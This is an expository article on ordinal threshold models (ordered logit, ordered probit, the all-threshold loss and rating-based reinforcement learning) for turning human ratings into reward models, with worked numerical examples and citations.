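# Ordinal threshold models for ratings in reward learning

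## Why not treat a five-point rating as a number?

Ordinal threshold models are statistical models for answers on an ordered scale, such as one to five stars or "disagree, neutral, agree". They treat each answer as a coarse measurement of an unobserved continuous quantity. Developers collect many such answers in reward learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from human judgements what counts as good behaviour. Threshold models are an alternative to the easiest way of using these answers, which is to treat "3 out of 5" as the number 3.

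### Reward models and human feedback

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a single number to a response, or a stretch of behaviour, for how good it is. Developers need one when they can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it. They then train a policy, the system that writes the answers or moves the robot, to produce behaviour that scores high.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled this scheme up to deep neural networks. While the policy learned to increase its predicted reward in a simulated world, people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. At the same time, the reward model learned to fit the choices gathered so far. With 900 such choices, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made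 reward function.

Language models go through much the same procedure. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number.

The two main forms of human judgement are ratings and comparisons. A rating gives a single item a label from an ordered set of categories, while a comparison picks the better of two items. Lambert describes training on relative judgements as common practice, with ratings often serving as side information. One reason is that people find it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, as Christiano and colleagues found, especially in simulated robotics.

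### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r_A and r_B for the rewards of two items. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of preference, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 and called its parameters "playing strengths", and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Chess players know a close relative as the Elo rating.

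To train a reward model this way, developers minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all comparisons. The loss is small when the model scores the chosen item well above the rejected one.

Only differences in reward enter the formula. Adding 100 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot fix the position of zero. Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could even have its own added constant without changing the fit. A choice between two excellent answers therefore looks like a choice between two terrible ones if the gap in reward is equal. Ratings carry the missing information, because a person who gives both answers a 1 has told the developer that both are bad.

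### Fitting ratings by squared error

The usual shortcut is to take the label as a measurement and run an ordinary regression. The developer trains the reward model to minimise

Σ (y − r(x))²

where y is the rating, a number from 1 to 5, and r(x) is the model's score for item x. For an item with many ratings, the score that minimises this sum is their average. Squared-error fitting is thus a way of predicting average ratings, and anything wrong with averaging ratings is wrong with it too.

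Treating a five-point rating as a number assumes, first, that the steps between categories are equal. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, give an example from the evaluation of machine-written text. On a six-point fluency scale, the distance from "very disfluent" to "disfluent" has to equal the distance from "slightly disfluent" to "slightly fluent", and the wording doesn't guarantee this. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that five ordered categories could be relabeled A to E, or 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without losing any information. The usual labels, 1 to 5, are also a choice, and the raters did not make it. The choice of numbers can change which answer has the higher average. Suppose one answer receives two 4s and another receives a 2 and a 5. With the usual labels, the first answer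 leads by 4 to 3.5. With 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, it trails by 16 to 21.5.

Minimizing squared error also treats ratings of every answer as equally noisy, whether people disagree about the answer or all judge it alike. It gives the maximum-likelihood fit when each rating equals a true score plus a normally distributed error with the same spread for all items.

The last assumption is that the scale has no floor or ceiling. Adding a normally distributed error to a score of 4.8 can give 5.6, but a rater who would like to give 5.6 has to give 5. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial on ordinal regression for psychologists, say the most important weakness of treating ratings as numbers is that the steps between ratings may be unequal. They add that answers may be far from normally distributed, particularly where very low or very high ratings are frequent, and that a model that treats ratings as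 numbers cannot account for unequal variances and sometimes cannot detect them.

A threshold model assumes that an unobserved number, the latent reward, lies behind a person's ratings and choices. Each time someone rates an item, random noise shifts that number up or down. On a five-point scale, four cutpoints divide the latent scale into five intervals, and the rating records only which interval the noisy value falls in. The developer estimates the cutpoints from the data together with the rewards, so "4" may cover a wide stretch of the latent scale and "3" a narrow one. The lowest and highest intervals have no outer limit, which accounts for the floor and ceiling of the rating scale. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on reward modelling with ordinal feedback, describes logistic noise as the most common choice, which gives the ordered logit model, and normal noise as the alternative,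 which gives ordered probit.

### When averaging reverses the order

A small example shows how misleading an average rating can be. The cutpoints are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a noisy reward below 0 produces a rating of 1 and one above 3 produces a 5. Item A has a latent mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Item B has a higher latent mean, 3.5, but a standard deviation of 3. With normal noise, the ratings are as follows.

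| Item | Latent mean | Standard deviation | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 33.6% | 65.5% | 4.65 |
| B | 3.5 | 3 | 12.2% | 8.1% | 10.6% | 12.5% | 56.6% | 3.93 |

B is the better item on the latent scale, but its average rating is 0.7 points lower because ratings cannot go above 5. When B's noisy reward is 7, it gets a rating of 5, the same as it would for 3.1. When the reward is −1, the rating drops to 1. The scale therefore cuts off B's high draws but keeps most of the effect of its low ones. An answer that some readers love and others find useless would plausibly behave like B. Extra raters would not help, because the table already shows the averages for an unlimited number of raters.

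The reversal can happen only if the two items have different amounts of noise. An average rating on this scale equals 1 plus, for each cutpoint, the chance that the noisy reward lies above it. The four chances are roughly 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.66 for A, and 0.88, 0.80, 0.69 and 0.57 for B. If two items have the same noise, the one with the higher latent mean has the higher chance at every cutpoint, so it also has the higher average rating, wherever the cutpoints lie.

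Average ratings don't preserve the size of the differences between items. If every item has a standard deviation of 1 and the latent mean rises in equal steps from 1.5 to 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the average rating rises from 3.00 to 3.93, 4.62 and 4.93. Equal improvements therefore add 0.93, then 0.69, then 0.31, so a policy trained on these averages has little to gain from making a good answer excellent. Training on them also favors consistent answers over variable ones near the top of the scale. For example, suppose one style of answer always has a latent mean of 3.5, while another has 2.5 half the time and 4.5 the other half. Both average 3.5 on the latent scale, but the consistent style has the higher average rating, 4.62 to 4.43.

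A threshold model with one noise level for all items would still reverse the order and place A above B, because if one rating is drawn for each item, A's is higher more often than B's. To recover the latent order, the model has to estimate a separate spread for each item, which requires several ratings per item or some way of predicting the spread. The distorted gaps are easier to correct, because cutpoints are enough when all items have equal noise.

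### What Liddell and Kruschke found

Psychologists have long argued over whether to treat ratings as numbers. The strongest recent criticism of the practice is Liddell and Kruschke (2018), *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. They call a model "metric" if it treats the labels as equally spaced numbers. They surveyed the articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", the usual name for agree-disagree scales, and found that every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric model.

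*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows that treating ratings as numbers can produce a false alarm (a difference where none exists), miss a real difference, or invert one. A figure in the paper plots the average rating against the latent mean and the latent standard deviation, and all three errors appear as pairs of points on it. The example above also reproduces them. If A and B have the same latent mean of 3.2 but keep their original spreads, their averages are 4.65 and 3.81, which is a false alarm. If B's latent mean is then raised to 5.8, its average is about 4.64, nearly the same as A's, so a large difference disappears. The paper also reports an inversion in real data, where a t test on the star ratings of two films and an ordered-probit model put the two means in opposite orders.

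Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ordinal measurements neither solves nor eases the problem, so a developer cannot avoid it by asking five questions about each answer and taking the mean. They further found that an analyst who only ever treats the ratings as numbers cannot be sure of noticing the problem. They recommend ordered-probit models or something similar.

The argument has only partly changed practice. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from the 2024 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Those papers fitted 28 predictive models to ordinal data, of which 10 were threshold models and 13 were some form of linear regression. Syiem and Velloso also report that researchers still dispute whether the summed answers to many related questions may be treated as a number, but largely agree that the answer to a single question should not be.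 A one-to-five rating of a chatbot's reply is normally the answer to a single question, so this agreement applies to it.

### The case for the shortcut

Squared error needs no cutpoints or assumptions about the shape of the noise, any regression software can fit it, and its output is a predicted rating. It also works better than the example of A and B suggests. *Development of the SWB-HL*, a study of well-being among older adults with hearing loss, ran Liddell and Kruschke's code on 173 people's answers to 18 five-point questions. The question averages from the metric and ordered-probit models correlated at 0.92, which is close agreement but leaves room for some pairs of questions to swap order. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, a simulation study, found that standard numerical tests held up well on rating scales and lost only a modest amount of statistical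 power.

Howcroft and Rieser measured a larger loss. They fitted ordered-probit models to several sets of human ratings of machine-written text, used the fitted models to simulate experiments comparing two systems, and checked how often ordinal and linear analyses found the true difference. The ordinal model found it more often at every size of difference, most clearly when the ratings were noisy. With 50 texts, it had about as much power as the linear model had with 100.

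*Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020), a paper on factor analysis, raises a good objection to this sort of evidence. A simulation that generates ratings by dividing a normal variable into categories will favour the model that assumes ratings arise that way. One could as easily design a simulation in which the linear model is true and the ordinal model is biased. Latent normality is also an assumption, and researchers seldom test it. The paper concludes that the two treatments are equally defensible for questions with three to six categories, but it does not extend this conclusion to yes-or-no questions.

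The same paper raises the possibility of defining an item's true score as its expected rating. Under that definition, the example contains no error, because A has the higher expected rating and is therefore better. A developer who only wants high average ratings can accept this definition, but it fits less well with a reward model that must also predict comparisons. If the noisy rewards of A and B decided a direct choice between them, B would win about 54% of the time, and a model that scores A higher cannot predict a majority for B.

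Results from reward learning are mixed. Christiano and colleagues tried fitting exact reward totals from the simulator with squared error instead of learning from comparisons. Neither method consistently won in Atari games, but squared error did much worse in simulated robotics, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. Five-point ratings, however, cannot vary that much. With human labels for language models, regression on the ratings has done well against Bradley-Terry training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports near-equal benchmark scores of 92.7 and 93.0, and *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a large advantage for regression. Neither comparison included a threshold model.

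The paper on factor analysis reports the usual advice in the methods literature, which is to use an ordinal model when there are few categories or when answers pile up at one end, but disputes it. The example supports the advice about answers that pile up. With a standard deviation of 1, raising the latent mean from 1 to 2, in the middle of the scale, raises the average rating by 0.95, so a developer whose ratings spread evenly around the middle loses almost nothing by treating them as numbers. When raters give mostly 4s and 5s, an equal rise in the latent mean raises the average rating by only 0.31.

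## How do ordered logit and ordered probit turn a reward into a rating?

To undo the crowding at the ends of a rating scale, a threshold model needs a formula for the chance of each rating, given an item's latent reward. Call that reward r and the random noise around it ε. With cutpoints b_1 < b_2 < b_3 < b_4, the rater answers k or lower whenever r + ε is at most b_k, which happens when ε is at most b_k − r. If F(t) is the chance that the noise is t or less, then

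P(rating ≤ k) = F(b_k − r)

and the chance of one particular rating is the difference between two neighbouring values:

P(rating = k) = F(b_k − r) − F(b_{k−1} − r)

Because the end categories are open, F(b_0 − r) is 0 and F(b_5 − r) is 1. In ordered logit, F is the logistic function σ from the Bradley-Terry formula. In ordered probit, F is Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

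With cutpoints b_k of −2, −0.5, 0.8 and 2.2, and an answer with reward r = 1, the differences b_k − r are −3, −1.5, −0.2 and 1.2. Under ordered logit, the probabilities of a rating of at most 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.047, 0.182, 0.450 and 0.769. The gaps between successive values, counting from 0 up to 1, are the probabilities of the five ratings: 0.047, 0.135, 0.268, 0.318 and 0.231. The reward lies in the interval for a 4, and 4 is the most likely rating, but about two raters in three will give a different one.

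If the reward rises from 1 to 2, the chance of a 5 rises from 0.231 to 0.450. The odds of a 5, which are the chance of a 5 divided by the chance of any lower rating, rise from 0.30 to 0.82, a factor of 2.72. The odds of a 4 or better rise by the same factor, from 1.22 to 3.32. Under ordered logit, the logarithm of the odds of a rating above k is r − b_k, so each additional unit of reward multiplies those odds by e, about 2.72, at every cutpoint.

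This property gave ordered logit its other name, the proportional odds model. *Order Matters*, a paper on models for ordered responses, lists several forerunners from 1967 onwards but mainly credits the statistician Peter McCullagh, who published the general theory in 1980. Ordered probit is older, dating to a 1957 paper by John Aitchison and Samuel Silvey. In both classical models, the latent quantity is a weighted sum of measured features, such as a patient's age and dose. Chu and Ghahramani (2005) replaced the sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions that also represents the uncertainty about each item, and applied it to tasks that included predicting people's ratings from other people's. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) use the same combination of Gaussian process and threshold model in *POLAR*, a toolbox for tuning robots to a person's liking, to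 learn a latent reward from ordered labels. A chatbot's reward model uses a neural network instead, with the same formulas for the rating probabilities.

### Logistic or normal noise

The standard deviation is about 1.81 for standard logistic noise and 1 for standard normal noise, so reward and cutpoint values from one model can't be used unchanged in the other. The table gives the rating probabilities for r = 1 and the same four cutpoints under three kinds of noise.

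| Noise | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, standard deviation 1.81 | 0.047 | 0.135 | 0.268 | 0.318 | 0.231 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.81 | 0.049 | 0.155 | 0.252 | 0.290 | 0.254 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.001 | 0.065 | 0.354 | 0.464 | 0.115 |

Logistic and normal noise with the same spread produce nearly the same ratings. The two models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, but the probit rewards and cutpoints are smaller by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 1.8. Christensen, in *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal*, describes three other choices of F, two of them asymmetric. He notes that several choices usually fit about equally well and recommends using the one that is easiest to interpret.

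The choice between logit and probit matters in the tails. Suppose an answer has a reward of 6, far above every cutpoint, and someone gives it a 1, perhaps by misreading the scale. The chance of this is about 1 in 3,000 under ordered logit. It is about 1 in 190,000 under ordered probit with the same noise standard deviation, so the stray rating counts as much stronger evidence that the answer is bad. Tucker and colleagues found that the logistic function worked better in their toolbox, which they attributed to its heavier tails. The logistic function seems a sensible default for ratings from crowd workers, some of whom will click the wrong button.

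### How one rating changes the reward

Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for a single rating y is

L = −log[F(b_y − r) − F(b_{y−1} − r)]

This loss is small when the model gave the observed rating a high probability. To see how it moves the reward, differentiate with respect to r. Writing f for the slope of F, the derivative is

dL/dr = [f(b_y − r) − f(b_{y−1} − r)] / [F(b_y − r) − F(b_{y−1} − r)]

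For the logistic function, f equals F(1 − F). The top of the fraction then factors into the bottom multiplied by one minus the two values of F, which leaves

dL/dr = 1 − F(b_y − r) − F(b_{y−1} − r)

The first two terms together are the model's probability of a rating above y, and the last is its probability of a rating below y. The gradient is therefore the first probability minus the second, and training moves r in the direction opposite to the gradient.

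For the answer with r = 1, a rating of 3 gives a gradient of 1 − 0.450 − 0.182 = 0.37, so training lowers the reward. A rating of 5 gives 1 − 1 − 0.769 = −0.77, which raises it. A rating of 4 gives −0.22, which raises it slightly, even though 4 was already the most likely rating. The gradient for a 4 is zero at r = 1.5, the midpoint of its interval, and the gradient for a 3 is zero at r = 0.15. The gradient for a 1 shrinks as the reward falls, and the gradient for a 5 shrinks as the reward rises, but neither reaches zero.

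Under ordered logit, the gradient also stays between −1 and 1, however surprising the rating. Under squared error it grows in proportion to the miss, and it also grows under ordered probit. For the stray 1 on an answer with a reward of 6, the gradient is 1.0 under ordered logit and about 2.5 under ordered probit with noise of equal spread.

Each rating also moves cutpoints. When the answer with r = 1 receives a 3, the derivative of the loss is 0.56 for b_2 and −0.92 for b_3. A training step therefore lowers b_2 and raises b_3, which widens the interval for a 3. The other two cutpoints don't move. Over many ratings, these small moves make each category's interval wider or narrower depending on the range of quality over which raters choose it.

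### What ratings alone cannot determine

The three derivatives in that example, 0.37, 0.56 and −0.92, add up to zero apart from rounding because the formula depends only on the differences b_k − r. Adding 100 to every reward and cutpoint therefore changes no probability. An answer with reward 101 and cutpoints at 98, 99.5, 100.8 and 102.2 has the same rating probabilities as the one above.

The unit of measurement is equally free. To see this, write the noise scale s into the formula, as Tucker and colleagues do:

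P(rating ≤ k) = F((b_k − r)/s)

Doubling r, all the cutpoints and s leaves every fraction unchanged. Christensen states the general result that an analyst can recover differences in location and ratios of scale from ordinal data, but not the absolute location or scale of the latent variable.

Developers deal with this by convention, setting s to 1 and fixing one location, for example by putting the first cutpoint at zero or making the average reward zero. A negative reward then has no meaning of its own, and whether r = −0.3 is a poor score depends on which interval it falls in. The size of a reward gap also depends on the raters, because the model measures gaps in units of noise. If careless raters add twice as much noise as careful ones, the gaps between the same answers come out half as large.

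Even so, ratings leave only one free constant in the reward for the whole dataset, rather than one per prompt as comparisons within prompts do, because every answer has to fit the same four cutpoints. A developer can therefore say that an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another, as long as raters use the same cutpoints for both.

### Keeping the cutpoints in order

If b_2 ever moved above b_3 during training, the formula would give a rating of 3 a negative probability, and the logarithm in the loss would not exist. The usual remedy is to learn the gaps rather than the cutpoints. The first cutpoint is a free number a_1, and each later one adds a positive step:

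b_1 = a_1, and b_k = b_{k−1} + exp(a_k)

An exponential is always positive, so the cutpoints stay in order whatever values the optimiser gives the a's. The developer can therefore train the a's alongside the network by ordinary gradient descent. In the example, the gaps between cutpoints are 1.5, 1.3 and 1.4, which correspond to free parameters of 0.41, 0.26 and 0.34.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* compares this exponential method with one that lets the cutpoints move freely, then shifts them after every step to the nearest values that are in the right order and at least a minimum gap apart. The exponential method was more robust across datasets and models, but a very negative a_k makes the gap nearly zero and can cause numerical problems.

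### Rewards that grow without limit

Fixing the noise at 1 settles the scale only if the data contain noise. A network may fit its training ratings so well that every answer's reward lies inside the interval for the rating it received. Multiplying all rewards and cutpoints by 10, with the noise unchanged, then keeps every answer in the right interval but puts it ten times further from the borders, so the model gives each observed rating a higher probability. Multiplying by 100 raises these probabilities further. Increasing the scale in this way amounts to assuming that the raters make no random errors.

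*Beyond Binary Preferences* proves that if some combination of rewards and cutpoints places every training example strictly inside its correct interval, then scaling both by any factor above 1 lowers the loss. The loss tends to zero as the factor grows, so no finite solution minimizes it. The paper works with graded comparisons, which record which of two answers is better and by how much, so its latent quantity is the difference between two rewards. The proof also holds for single ratings if the reward r replaces that difference.

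The condition that the data are fitted perfectly is easy to meet when each answer has one rating and the network is large enough to memorise them all. It cannot be met if two people give the same answer different ratings, because one reward cannot lie in two intervals. The table shows what happens to the answer with r = 1 as its reward and the cutpoints grow together, first when one person rates it 4, which matches its interval, and then when a second person rates it 3.

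| Scaling factor | Probability of a 4 | Loss for the 4 | Loss for the 3 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.14 | 1.32 | 2.46 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 1.32 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 4.04 |

Scaling always lowers the loss when the 4 is the only rating, but when the 3 is included, the total loss is lowest at a scaling factor between 3 and 4. Beyond that point, the loss for the 3 rises faster than the loss for the 4 falls. Collecting several ratings per answer therefore partly solves the problem, because the model can estimate how noisy the raters are from their honest disagreement.

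*Beyond Binary Preferences* limits the cutpoints by adding a penalty to the loss, λ(b_1² + b_2² + b_3² + b_4²), where the developer chooses λ. In the example, multiplying the cutpoints by 10 raises the sum of their squares from 9.73 to 973. Since the loss can never fall below zero, the penalty eventually outweighs any further reduction in the loss, and the cutpoints stop growing. In a training run without the penalty, they kept growing to the end, the outer ones fastest. The theorem would lead one to expect this, though a finite run cannot show whether the cutpoints would grow forever or were slowly approaching a distant optimum.

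As a side effect, the penalty fixes the free constant, because shifting the cutpoints so that they average zero minimises their sum of squares. In the example they average 0.125, so a penalised fit would lower every cutpoint and the reward by 0.125, giving a reward of 0.875.

The penalty keeps the cutpoints finite but does not seem to do the same for the rewards, although *Beyond Binary Preferences* states that it ensures a finite best solution. If an answer has only ever received a 5 and the top cutpoint is held at 2.2, its loss is 0.06 at a reward of 5 and 0.0004 at a reward of 10, so a flexible network can still reduce the loss by raising the reward. These reductions soon become tiny, and in practice training ends before they matter much. A developer who plans to optimise a policy against these rewards may still want to add a small penalty on the rewards themselves, because the scores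 of the best answers are the least constrained. Another drawback of the existing penalty is that it makes the size of a reward depend partly on λ, which has nothing to do with the raters.

### The all-threshold loss

One can learn from ratings with cutpoints and without a probability model. Rennie and Srebro, in *Loss Functions for Preference Levels*, a 2005 study of film ratings and similar data, treat a rating as a set of yes-or-no facts about the cutpoints. A 3 on a five-point scale means that the reward belongs above b_1 and b_2 and below b_3 and b_4. The all-threshold loss adds up one penalty per cutpoint, which is small if the reward is well on the correct side and large if it is on the wrong side. With the logistic penalty, the loss for a rating y is

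Σ_{k<y} −log σ(r − b_k) + Σ_{k≥y} −log σ(b_k − r)

For the answer with r = 1, the two losses compare as follows.

| Rating received | Ordered logit loss | Ordered logit gradient | All-threshold loss | All-threshold gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 5.81 | 2.55 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.77 | 2.81 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 0.37 | 1.31 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.14 | −0.22 | 1.11 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 1.46 | −0.77 | 2.31 | −1.45 |

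The all-threshold gradient for each rating is the average rating that the cutpoint formula predicts, here 3.55, minus the rating received, so it falls by exactly 1 from each rating to the next. If an answer has many ratings and the network can set its reward freely, training stops where the predicted average equals the observed average. The all-threshold loss therefore ranks answers with many ratings in the same order as their average ratings. It corrects the distorted gaps near the ends of the scale, but it would always place the consistent item A above the more variable and better item B.

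Rennie and Srebro compared it with an immediate-threshold loss, which keeps only the penalties for the two cutpoints on either side of the rating. The difference between that and ordered logit is smaller than it looks. For the logistic function, the ordered logit loss for a middle category can be rewritten as

L = −log σ(b_y − r) − log σ(r − b_{y−1}) − log(1 − e^{−(b_y − b_{y−1})})

The first two terms are the immediate-threshold loss. The third depends only on the gap between the cutpoints and becomes very large as the gap closes, which keeps the cutpoints apart. So for fixed cutpoints, the two losses have the same gradient with respect to the reward. The rewritten form is also more numerically stable, because the difference between two values of F that are both nearly 0 or both nearly 1 can round to zero.

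Using all the cutpoints is attractive because it penalises larger misses more heavily. The absolute error, the number of categories by which a prediction misses, equals the number of cutpoints that the prediction puts on the wrong side. The all-threshold loss replaces each of these counts with a smooth penalty. In *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*, Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2014) prove that, under mild conditions, a model that minimises this loss with unlimited data also has the smallest possible expected absolute error. They show that ordered logit shares this property. However, their basic proof lets the distance to each cutpoint vary freely from item to item. A model with shared cutpoints is more restricted, so they need extra conditions to cover it.

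On film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, Rennie and Srebro found that the all-threshold loss had clearly lower average absolute error than the alternatives but predicted at most slightly more ratings exactly. Least squares missed by 1.33 stars on average, while every other method missed by less than 0.8. That gap probably overstates the advantage of the threshold losses. If the five ratings were equally common, always guessing 3 would miss by only 1.2, so the least-squares baseline must have been poor. In a fairer test, Pedregosa and colleagues built a threshold loss designed for squared error, and it beat ordinary least squares on seven of nine datasets.

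The all-threshold loss doesn't give a probability for each rating. Converting the five losses in the table back into probabilities gives numbers that add up to 0.76 instead of 1. Ordered logit is therefore better for a developer who wants to know how often an answer will receive a 1, or to combine ratings with other feedback in one likelihood. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tested both losses and generally got better results with the likelihood.

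### One set of cutpoints for every item

So far we have assumed that the same cutpoints apply to every item. This assumption can fail in a way that no choice of reward can fix. For example, adding sources to an answer might reliably lift it out of the bottom two categories but make no difference between a 4 and a 5. Ordered logit uses one number for the effect of sources at all four cutpoints, so it will underestimate the effect at the bottom and overestimate it at the top.

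The standard way to test whether two groups of items share the same cutpoints is to fit the model once with common cutpoints and once with separate ones, and check whether the second fit is better by more than chance would explain. Christensen (2016), in *A Tutorial on fitting Cumulative Link Models with the ordinal Package*, applies this test to a small experiment in which nine judges rated the bitterness of eight bottles of wine from 1 to 5. In half the bottles, the juice had been in contact with the grape skins. With common cutpoints, skin contact raises latent bitterness by 1.53. With separate cutpoints, it lowers the four cutpoints by 1.62, 1.51, 1.67 and 1.05, which is close to one uniform shift. Twice the gain in log-likelihood is 0.57 for three extra parameters. Chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about 90% of the time, so there is no reason here to drop the assumption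 of common cutpoints. But the test had little chance of detecting a difference, because there were only 72 ratings and the standard errors of the shifts ran from about 0.6 to 1.2.

Christensen uses the same method to test whether the cutpoints are equally spaced. The estimated gaps shrink from 2.60 to 2.22 to 1.54, but the test does not reject a constant gap of about 2.12 (p = 0.25). A model with equal gaps still differs from squared error because its lowest and highest categories are unbounded.

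For a reward model, the groups might be coding questions and requests for poems, or short and long answers. The developer can keep the trained rewards, fit the cutpoints separately in each group, and compare the losses on held-out ratings. Held-out loss is a better guide than a significance test, because reward datasets are large enough for the test to detect differences too small to matter.

In *Ordinal regression models*, Williams (2008) warns that real data often violate the assumptions of these models. Effects can differ between cutpoints, but he also stresses unequal noise, which can do far more harm here than in ordinary regression. Items A and B had unequal noise, and a model can allow for this by letting the noise scale s depend on the item. In the wine data, the estimated noise for wines made at a warm temperature was 1.10 times that for wines made at a cold one, a difference that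 chance could easily explain.

Letting the cutpoints themselves vary is a repair with more serious drawbacks. If each cutpoint moves with a feature at its own rate, two of them will cross at some value of that feature, and the model then produces negative probabilities. Varying the cutpoints also weakens the common scale. If poems receive higher ratings than code and the model has separate cutpoints for each, the ratings alone can't show whether the poems are better or raters are more lenient about poetry. This is why the wine test has three extra parameters instead of four, because one of the four shifts could equally well be a change in bitterness. Giving every type of prompt its own cutpoints brings back the free constants that made comparisons uninformative about absolute quality.

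### Rarely used categories

The position of a cutpoint depends on how many ratings fall on each side of it. Suppose 1,000 ratings go to answers of equal reward, and only ten of them are 1s. The estimate of b_1 is then about 4.6 below the reward, with a standard error of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for a cutpoint that splits the ratings in half. If a middle category has no ratings, the loss keeps falling as its two cutpoints move closer together, so its interval shrinks to zero. If an end category is empty, its cutpoint moves towards infinity.

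In the wine data, no judge gave a cold wine a 5 or a warm wine a 1. When Christensen let the cutpoints differ by temperature, the software estimated the cutpoint between 4 and 5 for cold wines at 24.9, with no usable standard error. The maximum likelihood estimate is infinite, and the program stopped where the likelihood became flat. The other estimates and the likelihood were still sound, so the test of whether the cutpoints were the same at both temperatures was still valid (p = 0.37).

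Reward datasets can have the same problem, since a capable language model rarely gets a 1. A penalty on the cutpoints keeps b_1 finite, but with few ratings its position will depend as much on λ as on the raters. Merging the category with its neighbour is often cleaner. In a threshold model, this only removes one cutpoint. If ratings of 1 and 2 are merged, the answer with r = 1 has a 0.182 chance of landing in the new bottom category, and its chances of a 3, 4 or 5 don't change. However, the model no longer learns to tell a bad answer from a terrible one, which is the distinction the developer most needs for some uses.

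## How does rating-based reinforcement learning work?

Ordered logit learns the cutpoints between categories by gradient descent, so the cutpoints around a seldom-used category are poorly determined. Rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL) instead sets the cutpoints by counting ratings. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed it for simulated robots in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, as an alternative to learning from comparisons. They wanted to capture the information about absolute quality that comparisons leave out.

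### From a clip to a probability

A person watches a short clip of the robot, called a segment, and gives it one of n ratings, numbered from 0 to n − 1. With four ratings, the labels might be "very bad", "bad", "good" and "very good". White and colleagues call these categories "classes".

The reward model scores every moment of the segment separately, from the robot's state and its action. The sum of these scores is the segment's predicted return, with a discount factor γ that gives later moments a little less weight:

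R̂ = r̂_1 + γ r̂_2 + γ² r̂_3 + …

The person rates only the whole segment, so it takes many rated segments to work out which moments deserve the credit.

The method then rescales the returns so that the lowest among the rated segments becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

R = (R̂ − R̂_min) / (R̂_max − R̂_min)

Multiplying every predicted reward by 10 leaves R unchanged, so unlike in ordered logit, training cannot lower the loss by scaling up the rewards. But the segments with the lowest and highest returns set the scale for all the others. If the lowest return is 0 and the highest rises from 10 to 20, R halves for every segment in between.

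The values 0 and 1 also serve as the outer boundaries, B_0 and B_n. To place the inner ones, the method sorts the segments by predicted return and divides the list so that each class holds as many segments as the person put in it. Suppose a person rates five segments bad, three ok and two good, and the ten rescaled returns are 0, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85 and 1. The boundary B_1 goes halfway between the fifth and sixth returns, at 0.40, and B_2 halfway between the eighth and ninth, at 0.775. The five segments below 0.40 may not be the five that the person rated bad, because the counts fix only the class sizes. Training on the loss has to move the right segments into each class. White and colleagues chose this rule because people may differ in how freely they give high ratings.

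The chance that the person gives the segment rating i is then

Q(i) = exp[−k(R − B_i)(R − B_{i+1})] / Σ_j exp[−k(R − B_j)(R − B_{j+1})]

If R lies between B_i and B_{i+1}, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent for class i is positive. The exponents for the other classes are negative, which makes class i the most likely rating. The developer sets k by hand, and a larger k describes a more consistent rater. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log Q(c) for a segment with rating c, summed over all rated segments. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy on the learned reward.

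### The squared term cancels

The formula looks like a row of bell curves, one per class. Multiplying out the exponent shows that it is something simpler:

−k(R − B_i)(R − B_{i+1}) = −kR² + k(B_i + B_{i+1})R − kB_iB_{i+1}

The term −kR² is the same for every class, so it cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. What remains in the exponent is a straight line in R. Dividing Q(i + 1) by Q(i) and taking the logarithm gives

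log[Q(i + 1)/Q(i)] = k(B_{i+2} − B_i)(R − B_{i+1})

The log-odds of two neighbouring classes are zero at the boundary between them and rise steadily with R. Statisticians call this an adjacent-category logit model. *Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable* (2020) sets out the simple version, in which each pair of neighbouring classes has its own intercept but all pairs share one slope. Psychologists use the same model for test questions with several levels of credit, and *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) traces that use to 1982.

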